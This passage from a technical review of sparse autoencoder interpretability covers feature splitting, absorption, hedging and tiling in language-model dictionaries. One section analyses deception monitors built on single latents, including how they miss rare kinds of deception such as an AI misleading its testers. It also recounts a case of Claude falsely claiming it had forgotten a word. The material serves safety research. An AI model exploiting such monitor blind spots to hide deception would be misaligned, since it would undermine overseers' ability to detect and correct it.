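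The difference was especially clear for Authority and Loyalty in the instruction-tuned Llama model, where the original directions had little effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that safety training had partly merged these concerns with social convention, so subtracting the convention scenarios removed some of the signal. However, using the latents at the strongest setting lowered this model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 or less with the original directions.

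The experiment shows that the ten latents together can shift moral answers. It does not show that morality has ten working parts, because adding the latents together produces a single direction. That direction may also recreate much of the original one. If ten perpendicular latents each have a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the foundation direction, the similarity of their sum is

$$\sqrt{10} \times 0.2 \approx 0.63$$

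Steering with each latent separately, or with the best one, three and five, would show how many are needed.

### Every count needs a cut-off

Researchers decide which latents belong to a concept in several ways. Templeton and colleagues mostly used prompts. In the simplest version, as in their test of cities and chemical elements, they inspected the latents that fired most strongly on one relevant prompt. These latents often responded to punctuation or particular words, so they also used sets of prompts, keeping the latents that fired on every relevant prompt and discarding those that fired on contrasting ones. To find latents for AIs that pretend to be good, for instance, they had Claude write a range of examples.

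Yu and colleagues used cosine similarity with a concept direction. Another option is the difference in firing rate, which is the share of deceptive texts on which a latent fires minus the same share for honest texts. OpenAI's search for "misaligned persona" latents used a similar comparison.

A made-up example shows how splitting affects these rules. Suppose a small dictionary has one deception latent, which fires on 90% of deceptive texts and 10% of honest ones. In a larger dictionary, four latents replace it, each firing on a separate quarter of the same texts, or 22.5% of the deceptive ones and 2.5% of the honest ones. Suppose also that the four decoder directions are perpendicular to each other and that the concept direction is their average, which is also the original latent's direction. Each of the four latents then has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the concept direction.

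| Rule for counting a latent | Small dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on all of five deceptive prompts | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Fires on at least one of five deceptive prompts | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Difference in firing rate of at least 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference in firing rate of at least 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

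The numbers for the prompt rules are averages over random choices of prompts. A latent that fires on 90% of deceptive texts has a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of firing on all five prompts. Each narrow latent has about a 0.06% chance ($0.225^5$). When the concept splits, it therefore seems to disappear under a strict rule and multiply under a loose one. If all five prompts described the same kind of deception, the strict rule would probably find the one latent for that kind and miss the other three.

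Loose rules also let in latents that match by chance. The Llama SAEs in Yu and colleagues' study have 131,072 latents in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If their decoder directions were random, about 90 would have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with any chosen direction. The expected number above 0.07 would be only 0.5. Keeping a fixed number of latents does not avoid the problem, because even a meaningless direction has a top ten. Yu and colleagues therefore compared their latents with a random baseline, and the Llama latents were well above it at every layer.

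Firing rates have a similar problem. Suppose a researcher has 100 deceptive texts and 100 honest ones, and that each of 10,000 latents has a 10% chance of firing on any text. By chance alone, roughly a hundred of them would fire on at least ten more deceptive texts than honest ones. More examples would reduce that number, but the researcher would still have to decide how large a difference is enough.

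Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025) use a more elaborate rule in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*. They score each decoder direction by combining how smoothly it varies across neurons that tend to be active together, how useful it is for predicting harmful requests, and how well steering with it prevents harmful answers without causing refusals of harmless requests. They keep the highest-scoring directions until these account for 95% of the total score. If each direction's score were 90% of the one before, this rule would keep 29 directions, compared with 22 for a 90% threshold and 44 for a 99% threshold.

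Yeon and colleagues think ordinary SAEs can break one coherent safety concept into several weakly aligned latents, because training treats the latents as independent. They add a training penalty that encourages smoother decoder directions. On Llama-3-8B, they measured the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. The penalty increased this gap by 20.1 percentage points on the JailbreakBench test and 16.8 on HarmBench, compared with an otherwise identical system. The improvement is consistent with their view that splitting weakens safety directions, though smoother directions might steer better for other reasons.

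### A monitor that watches one latent

Suppose a developer wants to detect when a model deceives its user, and finds a latent labelled "deception". If it is one of the four narrow latents in the example, monitoring it alone would catch less than a quarter of the deceptive texts. If deception had instead split into eleven latents, as the San Francisco feature did, and their frequencies followed Zipf's law, the most common latent would cover 33% of the cases that the eleven cover together, and the three most common would cover 61%.

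The rarest kinds of deception may be the most dangerous, and by the frequency rule an SAE is least likely to have latents for them. For example, an AI misleading its testers is probably much less common in text than a person lying to a spouse. A broad latent can also fail to fire on cases where narrower latents fire instead, an effect called feature absorption.

The label may also lead the developer to the wrong latent. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude claimed that it had, although its architecture does not allow it to forget on request. Among the latents active just before the answer, they noticed one for internal conflict. Clamping it to twice its highest observed value made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Clamping a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer. They write that they might not have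 predicted the conflict latent's role, so a developer choosing latents by name could easily have missed it.

This case also shows why one latent with a strong effect can be enough to change an answer but not to detect deception reliably. Reliable detection requires a signal that responds to every important form of deception.

Watching more latents increases coverage but also produces more false alarms. If each of 50 latents fired wrongly on 0.1% of answers, independently of the others, the monitor would sound a false alarm on 4.9% of answers. A latent for biding time would also fire when a user asked for help with a revenge story. Raising the alarm threshold would remove some of these errors, but the monitor would then miss weaker signs of real deception.

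Such failures are hard to measure. Templeton and colleagues tested the specificity of several simple latents by asking Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the text that activated each latent matched its description. When a latent fired strongly, the match was nearly always good. Sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present, was harder to test because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. A narrow latent can have excellent specificity and very poor sensitivity. Splitting may therefore improve specificity, which is easier to measure, while making a single latent less useful as a monitor.

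One way round this is to train a classifier on the activity of all the latents. Templeton and colleagues trained one on examples of secure and vulnerable code to find the unsafe code latent. Such a classifier can combine weak signals from many latents, so it matters less how finely the SAE has divided the concept. But it needs labelled examples, and a developer who has them could instead train a linear probe directly on the activations.

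For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues compared latents with such directions, computing each direction as a difference in means from the same examples they had used to find the latent. They could not interpret the directions, and in most cases steering with them did not change Claude's behaviour as expected, even where steering with the latent had worked. They had only a handful of examples for each concept, and they caution that the result does not count against probes trained on more data.

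## Why does training for sparsity split concepts?

An SAE's sparsity penalty is lower when one latent represents a combination of properties than when several latents represent the properties separately. Training therefore favors narrow latents whenever the dictionary has room for them, whether or not the language model represents the combinations as units.

### Colour and shape

Suppose a model reads about circles, squares and triangles, each of which is red, green or blue. It represents each colour and each shape by a direction of length 1, and all six directions are perpendicular to each other. The activation for a blue square is the sum of the blue and square directions.

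An SAE can represent the nine kinds of object with six "atomic" latents, one for each colour and each shape, or with nine combined latents, one for each kind. A blue square activates either two atomic latents, each at strength 1, or one combined latent, which points along the sum of the blue and square directions. That sum has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$.

| Representation of a blue square | Six atomic latents | Nine combined latents |
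|---|---|---|
| Active latents (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty, as a multiple of $\lambda$ | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The combined latents reconstruct the object equally well and reduce the loss by $0.59\lambda$, so a large dictionary has a lower loss with combinations even when colour and shape are independent. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, the sparsity penalty for the combined latent is $\lambda\sqrt{2 + 2c}$. The reduction in loss shrinks to $0.27\lambda$ when $c$ is 0.5, and disappears only when the directions are identical.

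Some SAEs have no sparsity penalty and instead allow a fixed number of latents to fire. In these SAEs, using one combined latent in place of separate ones allows another latent to fire. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a "red triangle" latent replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of properties. Suppose that descriptions of deception vary by deceiver, victim and motive, with five possibilities for each. Fifteen atomic latents could represent any case at a penalty of $3\lambda$, while 125 combined latents would reduce the penalty to $1.73\lambda$. A researcher who found 125 deception latents might therefore be seeing combinations of three independent properties.

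In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024), Demian Till used this argument to explain why Bricken and colleagues had found many latents for "the". He suggested that the model may represent only the word "the" and the subject of the text, while the SAE learns a latent for each common pairing of the two. Once these pairings cover nearly every use of the word, the SAE no longer needs a general latent for "the". A larger dictionary has room for rarer pairings, such as "the" in texts about topology.

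Combined latents take up space in the dictionary, however, and may displace latents for rare features. Till describes an SAE with three latents and three features, two of which are common and often occur together. Suppose that these two occur together on a share $q$ of tokens, and that the third occurs alone on a share $r$, always at strength 1. If the SAE replaces the third feature's latent with one for the common pair, it saves $0.59\lambda$ whenever the pair occurs. Each time the third feature occurs, the SAE saves a penalty of $\lambda$ but makes a squared error of 1. The replacement reduces the loss when

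$$0.59\,\lambda\, q > (1 - \lambda)\, r$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, this happens once the pair is about 15 times as common as the rare feature. A larger dictionary could hold both, but Till points out that the extra latents may instead represent the two common features in different proportions, because a single combined direction fits only one ratio between their strengths.

### How far the splitting can go

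By the triangle inequality, the sparsity penalty for reconstructing an activation exactly is at least $\lambda$ times its distance from the SAE's constant offset. An SAE reaches this minimum only if every active latent points straight from the offset to the activation. William Dorrell (2026) concludes in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that, with an unlimited dictionary, at least one optimal solution activates a single latent for each data point.

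Data points that lie on the same ray from the offset can share a latent. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four latents became active, one for each arm. Splitting therefore stops by itself if the data lie on a few rays.

The clock hand from earlier is different because every position of its tip lies on a separate ray. The four latents reconstruct every position exactly, but their average penalty is $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ times the minimum, so adding latents can still reduce the penalty by up to 21%.

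Even a one-dimensional property can occupy two latents. Dorrell shows that, with a very small penalty, the best SAE uses one latent for such a property if the property is at its lowest value more than half the time, and otherwise uses two latents with opposite directions. He cites earlier work that found such opposing pairs in SAEs trained on Gemma 2, among latents active on 10% to 50% of tokens.

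### A hole in the general latent

A sparse autoencoder can combine a general concept with a special case of it without extra latents, unlike colours with shapes. Suppose a model represents harm by a direction $h$ and weapons by a perpendicular direction $w$, both of length 1, and every text about weapons is also harmful. The activation is $h + w$ for texts about weapons and $h$ for other harmful texts.

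The natural dictionary has one latent for harm and another for weapons, both of which fire on a text about weapons, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. The SAE can reduce this to $1.41\lambda$ by adding the harm direction to the weapons latent and switching off the harm latent on those texts:

| Latent | Strength | Direction added when active | Fires on other harm | Fires on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
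| Harm | $\mathrm{ReLU}\big((h - w)\cdot x\big)$ | $h$ | yes | no |
| Weapons | $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\, w \cdot x\big)$ | $(h + w)/\sqrt{2}$ | no | yes |

The reconstruction is still exact. The harm latent adds the same direction as before, but its encoder now subtracts the weapons direction, so the latent doesn't fire when that direction is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect feature absorption and traced it to the combination of a sparsity penalty and hierarchical features.

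The researchers demonstrated this effect on artificial data with four features in a 50-dimensional space. One feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then changed the data so that one of the rarer features occurred only alongside the common one. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the two occurred together, so it missed a fifth of that feature's occurrences. The latents for the two independent features remained correct.

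A larger dictionary has separate latents for more special cases, so a general latent can fail to fire on more of the texts that fit its concept. If separate latents cover nine-tenths of harmful texts, the harm latent may fire only on the remaining tenth. Once they cover all harmful texts, the harm latent is no longer needed, and the result is ordinary feature splitting.

### Measuring absorption with first letters

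To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues tested with the first letter of a word, because it is a general property with a known answer for every example. They used Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each from Gemma Scope, a public set for that model. The prompts gave the model a few examples and then asked for the first letter of another word.

A linear probe was trained for each letter and compared with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to it. None of the SAEs matched the probes. Latents in low-L0 SAEs tended to miss many words but were usually right when they fired, while latents in high-L0 SAEs tended to miss fewer words but raise more false alarms.

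One SAE at layer 3 had a latent for words beginning with S. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.81. The latent fired on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead.

The decoder direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the S latent usually did, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe, so the "short" latent was supplying the information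 about the first letter.

Chanin and colleagues then measured how often this happens. They first identified every latent that detects a letter, because a letter can split without absorption. At layer 0, for example, one SAE had separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L. They counted an additional latent as part of a split if adding it to a combined classifier raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

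Next, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's latents fired. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

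Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones and smaller sets trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, with no clear pattern across layers. The measured rate is probably too low because it leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the letter's own latent fires only weakly. The method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

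*C$^{2}$R* (2026) reports absorption rates below 0.1 for Q, J and X in an SAE trained with an added penalty, so a rare letter need not have a higher absorption rate than a common one.

First letters may be an extreme case, because "short" always begins with S, while a text can mention weapons without being harmful. We therefore can't use the rates for letters to predict how much absorption to expect for harm. But they do show that a latent can look like a reliable detector and still miss cases for no apparent reason, which Chanin and colleagues consider an especially important problem for monitoring bias or deception.

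### When a broad latent costs less

A sparsity penalty can also favour a broad latent if several narrow properties occur at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this happens. In their model, each narrow concept has a direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is shared by the whole family, $r_i$ is specific to the concept, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the specific part. The vectors $v$ and $r_i$ are all perpendicular to each other and have length 1.

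If $k$ of these concepts are present, $k$ narrow latents reconstruct the activation exactly. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, they cost $\lambda k$. A single latent along $v$ costs only $\lambda$ but misses the specific parts, which adds a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The broad latent has the lower loss when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

For two concepts the threshold is $2\alpha^2$, and for five it is $1.25\alpha^2$. If only one concept is present, there is no threshold, because one narrow latent incurs the same sparsity penalty as the broad one and reconstructs the activation better. So if most harmful texts involve just one kind of harm, narrow latents have the advantage.

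Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that a broad latent replaces narrow ones, which is almost the reverse of what happened to "short". They also compare only two options, although a real SAE can mix broad and narrow latents. When they trained SAEs on artificial data, the SAEs switched to a broad latent near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings and kept a mixture in the other four.

### Hedging in a narrow dictionary

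A smaller dictionary allows less absorption but causes another error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when an SAE has too few latents to represent every feature, its latents mix in parts of correlated features.

Suppose that the SAE has only one latent for harm, and that a fifth of harmful texts concern weapons. If the latent points exactly along the harm direction, it misses the weapons component in a fifth of cases, for an average squared error of 0.20 per harmful text. Leaving aside the constant offset, the direction with the lowest error is

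$$h + 0.24\,w$$

scaled to length 1, which reduces the average error to 0.15. The latent is now slightly wrong about harm in general but reconstructs texts about weapons better. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with the same proportions and found nearly the same mixture, with the special case's share about a quarter of the general feature's.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not correct this, because the weapons component never makes the latent fire on additional texts. Similar mixing occurred when the two features were merely correlated, but a strong penalty could then prevent it. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent for one included a negative component of the other.

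| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | too narrow for a weapons latent | includes a weapons latent |
| Harm latent's decoder direction | $h + 0.24w$, scaled to length 1 | $h$ |
| Harm latent on texts about weapons | fires more strongly | does not fire |
| Part of the loss responsible | reconstruction error | sparsity penalty |
| Relation between the features | correlation is enough | one implies the other |

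To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. For comparison, they also continued training a copy without the new latents. If the original latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones took over, the original latents' decoder directions should move along the new latents' directions. The researchers measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected for random directions.

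All the SAEs compared on Gemma 2 2B, which had from 128 to 65,536 latents, showed hedging. It was much greater in the narrower ones, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer.

One test added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent whose direction changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. That existing latent had apparently contained part of the new latent's feature.

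Choosing a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption therefore makes hedging worse. Several modified SAEs are meant to reduce one or both errors, but Chanin and colleagues expect some absorption and some hedging to remain even in their own design.

### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE can have enough latents but allow too few of them to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on artificial data with five features, of which an average of two were present at a time. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but limited its L0 to 1.8. As it trained, the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature.

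This mixing improves the reconstruction because a latent that fires can also reconstruct part of a feature that often occurs with it. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of which were present on average, the researchers compared a trained SAE with one built from the correct directions, both with an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct one had an error of 4.88. Comparing SAEs only on reconstruction at a fixed L0 would therefore favour the wrong dictionary.

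An L0 of 18 also caused latents to mix features, but many latents remained correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. Features that tend not to occur together were mixed too, with opposite signs. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might include a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

In a real language model the correct L0 is unknown, so they developed an indirect measure. If each latent represents one feature, most decoder directions should overlap little with any given activation, whereas latents that mix features should overlap with many activations. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with dictionaries of 32,768 latents, this overlap began to rise sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also performed best at around this value on more than 100 classification tasks that used only a few latents at a time.

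Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared had about 43. If these values are too low, some of the latents that researchers count may be mixtures. But the best L0 may differ between GPT-2 and Gemma, and Gemma's first-letter latents were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

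### Which latents are stable?

Dorrell's paper brings several of these effects together by asking what must be true of a dictionary if no small change can reduce its loss. He derives a condition on the decoder directions and on which latents fire together. For two latents $d$ and $e$, each of which is sometimes inactive, it becomes

$$\min_{d\ \text{off}} \frac{z_e}{\bar{z}_e} - 1 \;\leq\; -\cos\theta \;\leq\; \max_{d\ \text{off}} \frac{z_e}{\bar{z}_e} - 1$$

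Here $z_e$ is the strength of latent $e$ on a token, $\bar{z}_e$ is its average over all tokens, and $\cos\theta$ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions. The minimum and maximum cover only the tokens on which $d$ is inactive, so $e$ must still vary enough when $d$ is off.

The full condition covers all the latents at once. For each latent $d$, the list of negative cosine similarities between $d$ and every latent in the dictionary must be a weighted average of the activity patterns that occur when $d$ is off. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of those patterns.

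Suppose latent $d$ fires on every harmful text and latent $e$ on every text about weapons. When the harm latent is off, the weapons latent is always off too, so both ends of the range are −1. The condition then requires a cosine similarity of exactly 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. Two distinct latents with full coverage therefore cannot both belong to an optimal dictionary.

Absorption solves the problem by switching off the harm latent on texts about weapons, so the weapons latent can range from zero to its full strength while the harm latent is off. Splitting harm into a separate latent for each kind has a similar effect. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

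The condition predicts that several kinds of latents can be stable:

- Latents for independent properties, such as French and dogs, because the range of one does not depend on whether the other is present.
- Latents for mutually exclusive categories, such as mammals and fish. If at least half of all tokens belong to none of the categories, the latents are stable whatever the angles between their directions.
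- Latents for strongly correlated properties, provided that each sometimes occurs at high strength without the other.

For value concepts, it therefore matters whether one concept strictly implies another. If some texts mention weapons in a museum, the weapons latent can fire while the harm latent is off, and the pair may satisfy the condition. Deception and manipulation could likewise have separate latents if each sometimes occurs without the other. But a general deception latent could not coexist with a latent for a narrower concept that always implies deception, unless the general latent failed to fire on the narrower cases.

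Latents for independent features can be stable at one dictionary size and still be replaced by latents for combinations at a larger one. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for French and one for dogs, and their directions are perpendicular. Under Dorrell's penalty, which is $2\lambda$ times the total strength, each latent fires at $1 - \lambda$ instead of 1. On a French text about dogs, the unexplained part of the activation then has length $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$. Dorrell shows that an extra latent can reduce the loss whenever any unexplained part is longer than $\lambda$, so a latent for French texts about dogs would help.

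A related condition, on features that have no latent, explains hedging. A dictionary can leave out a feature if that feature varies widely while each of the dictionary's latents is off. But if the dictionary has a latent for dogs and none for labradors, the labrador feature is always absent when the dog latent is off. The dog latent must then include part of the labrador direction, even if the model's dog and labrador directions are perpendicular.

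Dorrell tested the condition for pairs on a GPT-2 SAE trained on web text. He found no violations among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, which form about 14 million ordered pairs. He also found none on English Wikipedia, but he did find some when he applied the same SAE to French, German or computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired every time a grammatical latent for words such as "as" and "like" did, so the grammatical latent had become a strict special case of the loan-word latent.

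The division into latents therefore depends on the training text, and a dictionary trained on web pages may be poorly suited to other kinds of text. However, passing the test does not show that the latents are the model's own features. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and dictionaries of different sizes could all satisfy it.

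## Are the finer features parts of the model or products of the training?

Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for deception, while a large one has separate latents for fraud, bluffing, flattery and propaganda. The sparsity penalty gives an SAE a reason to make such divisions, but the language model may make them too. There are three accounts of what the model contains:

| Account | What the model represents | Number of latents as the dictionary grows |
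|---|---|---|
| Fine features | each kind of deception separately, by similar directions | rises until every kind has a latent, then stops |
| Composites | a few atomic features, such as deception, money and politics | rises while common combinations remain |
| Tiling | a continuous region in which kinds of deception shade into each other | can rise indefinitely |

Bricken and colleagues favoured the view that the finer features are parts of the model. Till argued that they are composites, in which case a latent for fraud would combine the features for deception and money. On the tiling account, the borders between latents are arbitrary, as in the clock-hand example.

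All three accounts predict that the narrow latents will have similar decoder directions, so the similarity researchers observe among split latents does not favour any of them. The right account may also differ between concepts.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested the composite account by training an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on model activations. They call the second SAE a meta-SAE and its units meta-latents. The meta-SAE rebuilds each latent's direction as a sum of a few parts that many latents share.

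A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents was trained on the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents, and about four meta-latents were active for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

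To test whether these parts were meaningful, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction was only slightly worse. A large SAE's latents therefore decompose into roughly the latents of a small SAE.

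However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. Some of the rest may be training noise, but some may be information specific to Einstein. A model that knows Einstein developed relativity needs some way to distinguish him from Max Planck, another famous German physicist.

The 55% could also arise if the fine features are real. Suppose each narrow feature in a family combines a shared direction with one of its own, as in Zhang and colleagues' model, and any two members have a cosine similarity of 0.55. A single meta-latent along the shared direction would then explain 55% of every member's direction, even though the language model represents each member separately.

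The Einstein example is better evidence that the finer features are composites, because its parts come from unrelated families. A cluster of similar scientists would explain the shared science component, but not the component for words that start with E. A more direct test would be to replace the Einstein latent with the sum of its parts while GPT-2 runs, and check whether the model still completes sentences about Einstein correctly.

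If one dictionary size captured the model's own features, it should also be the best at detecting familiar properties. Leask and colleagues tested this on eight labelled datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews, using the single most useful latent from each GPT-2 dictionary. The effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied by dataset.

### Covering a continuous shape

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied tiling directly in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a continuous shape, such as a circle or a sphere, instead of points along one direction. They trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle, and each SAE divided the circle into arcs. SAEs with more latents had shorter arcs and a slightly lower loss, and the loss could keep falling until dozens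 of latents covered the circle.

This could leave fewer latents for rare features. Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. The total loss is then

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = F$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$, $n_i$ is the number of latents that serve it, $L_i$ is the loss that remains when it occurs, and $F$ is the dictionary size. A feature that is simply on or off needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. A manifold can keep gaining, so an SAE may do better to put another latent on a common manifold than to represent a rare feature for the first time.

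The outcome depends on two rates. Suppose that the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each feature falls in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gains from tiling run out quickly, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, that number grows only as

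$$F^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, if $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large represents only five times as many features.

A single manifold can cause this. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, and $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$. A dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold.

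Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05. One of their guesses for $\alpha$, based on how language models improve with size, is between 0.07 and 0.34. An $\alpha$ in that range would be larger than this $\beta$, which would allow tiling to crowd out rare features.

Their other guess comes from how often latents fire in two Gemma SAEs. The frequencies fall with rank as power laws with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, and they take this to mean an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative and there would be no crowding out. Neither guess is reliable, since latents need not match features one to one.

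The shape of the manifold may matter more. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. On a plane, the loss would stop improving after about four latents, even if the dictionary were much larger.

The SAE's encoder may explain the difference. A latent with a threshold of 0.92 fires on points at distance 1 that lie within 23 degrees of its direction. At distance 2 it fires within 63 degrees, and at distance 0.5 it never fires. A latent therefore cannot fire on only one narrow arc when the strength of the feature varies.

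Harm varies in degree, from an insult to a massacre. If the strength of the model's representation varies with the degree of harm, tiling should stop early, and the number of latents would be a rough guide to the number of dimensions. If harmful texts instead lie on a thin shell, with different kinds of harm represented at similar strengths, the number of latents could grow to thousands while the number of dimensions stays the same.

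Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Densely packed latents should have neighbours that point in almost the same direction, but in some of these SAEs only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the SAE they examined more closely, the nearest neighbours of these latents were all dead.

This makes very dense tiling unlikely, but the test could miss coarser tiling. If 24 latents were evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours would have a cosine similarity of 0.966, just below that level. In six or eight dimensions, far more latents could fit at the same spacing.

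### Would another training run find the same latents?

When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, only 6% of latents lacked a match. Two SAEs would be unlikely to make the same divisions between latents if those divisions were completely arbitrary, so this is good evidence that most latents are not accidents of a particular training run.

Finding the same features in two SAEs does not show that they are the model's own features. SAE training favors combining properties that often occur together in every run, so two SAEs may well learn the same composites.

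The matching threshold of 0.7 would also miss differences in tiling. Suppose two SAEs each cover a circle with eight latents, but one set is rotated by 22.5 degrees, half the gap between neighbours. Every latent then has a counterpart with a cosine similarity of 0.92, even though all the borders between latents fall in different places. With four latents, the similarity would be 0.707, still above the threshold. Agreement may also be lower in larger dictionaries, where rare latents have few training examples.

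### What levelled off in the toy task

The parity experiment in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* seems to support a finite set of features, since the measured number levelled off when the sparsity penalty was strong enough. But that number is not a count of latents. The researchers computed each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activity and then calculated

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

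They call this the number of effective features. Four equally active latents count as 4, but if one has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, they count as only 1.2. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents fired at one point in the network but amounted to only 5,600 effective features.

The measure is useful for comparing whole networks, but it barely changes when rare concepts split. If a concept that accounts for one part in 100,000 of the activity split evenly into eleven latents, an effective count of 5,600 would rise by only 0.13. The measure could therefore plateau while rare concepts, which may include some kinds of deception, continue to split.

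These SAEs used the same weights in the encoder and the decoder, which may also have helped to produce the plateau. Shared weights rule out the absorption in the earlier example, where the harm latent's encoder subtracts the weapons direction but its decoder does not. Most large SAEs used to study language models have separate weights.

Too little pressure for sparsity can inflate the number of latents, as can too much. Strong pressure does this by rewarding composites. When the penalty on extra activity is very small, an SAE can use many latents for tiny improvements in reconstruction, which may explain why the count kept growing under the weakest penalty.

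### When a split saves bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose judging a dictionary by how briefly it describes the activations. They imagine sending the activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each token, the sender must name the active latents and give the strength of each. If a strength takes $B$ bits, the cost is at most about

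$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 F)$$

A larger dictionary usually lowers L0, but it takes more bits to name each active latent.

A GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength takes 1,405 bits to describe each token's activation. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active, but identifying it would take 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them.) The comparison favors the SAE because it doesn't count the 7% of variance lost in reconstruction, but it shows why the sparsest description is not the shortest.

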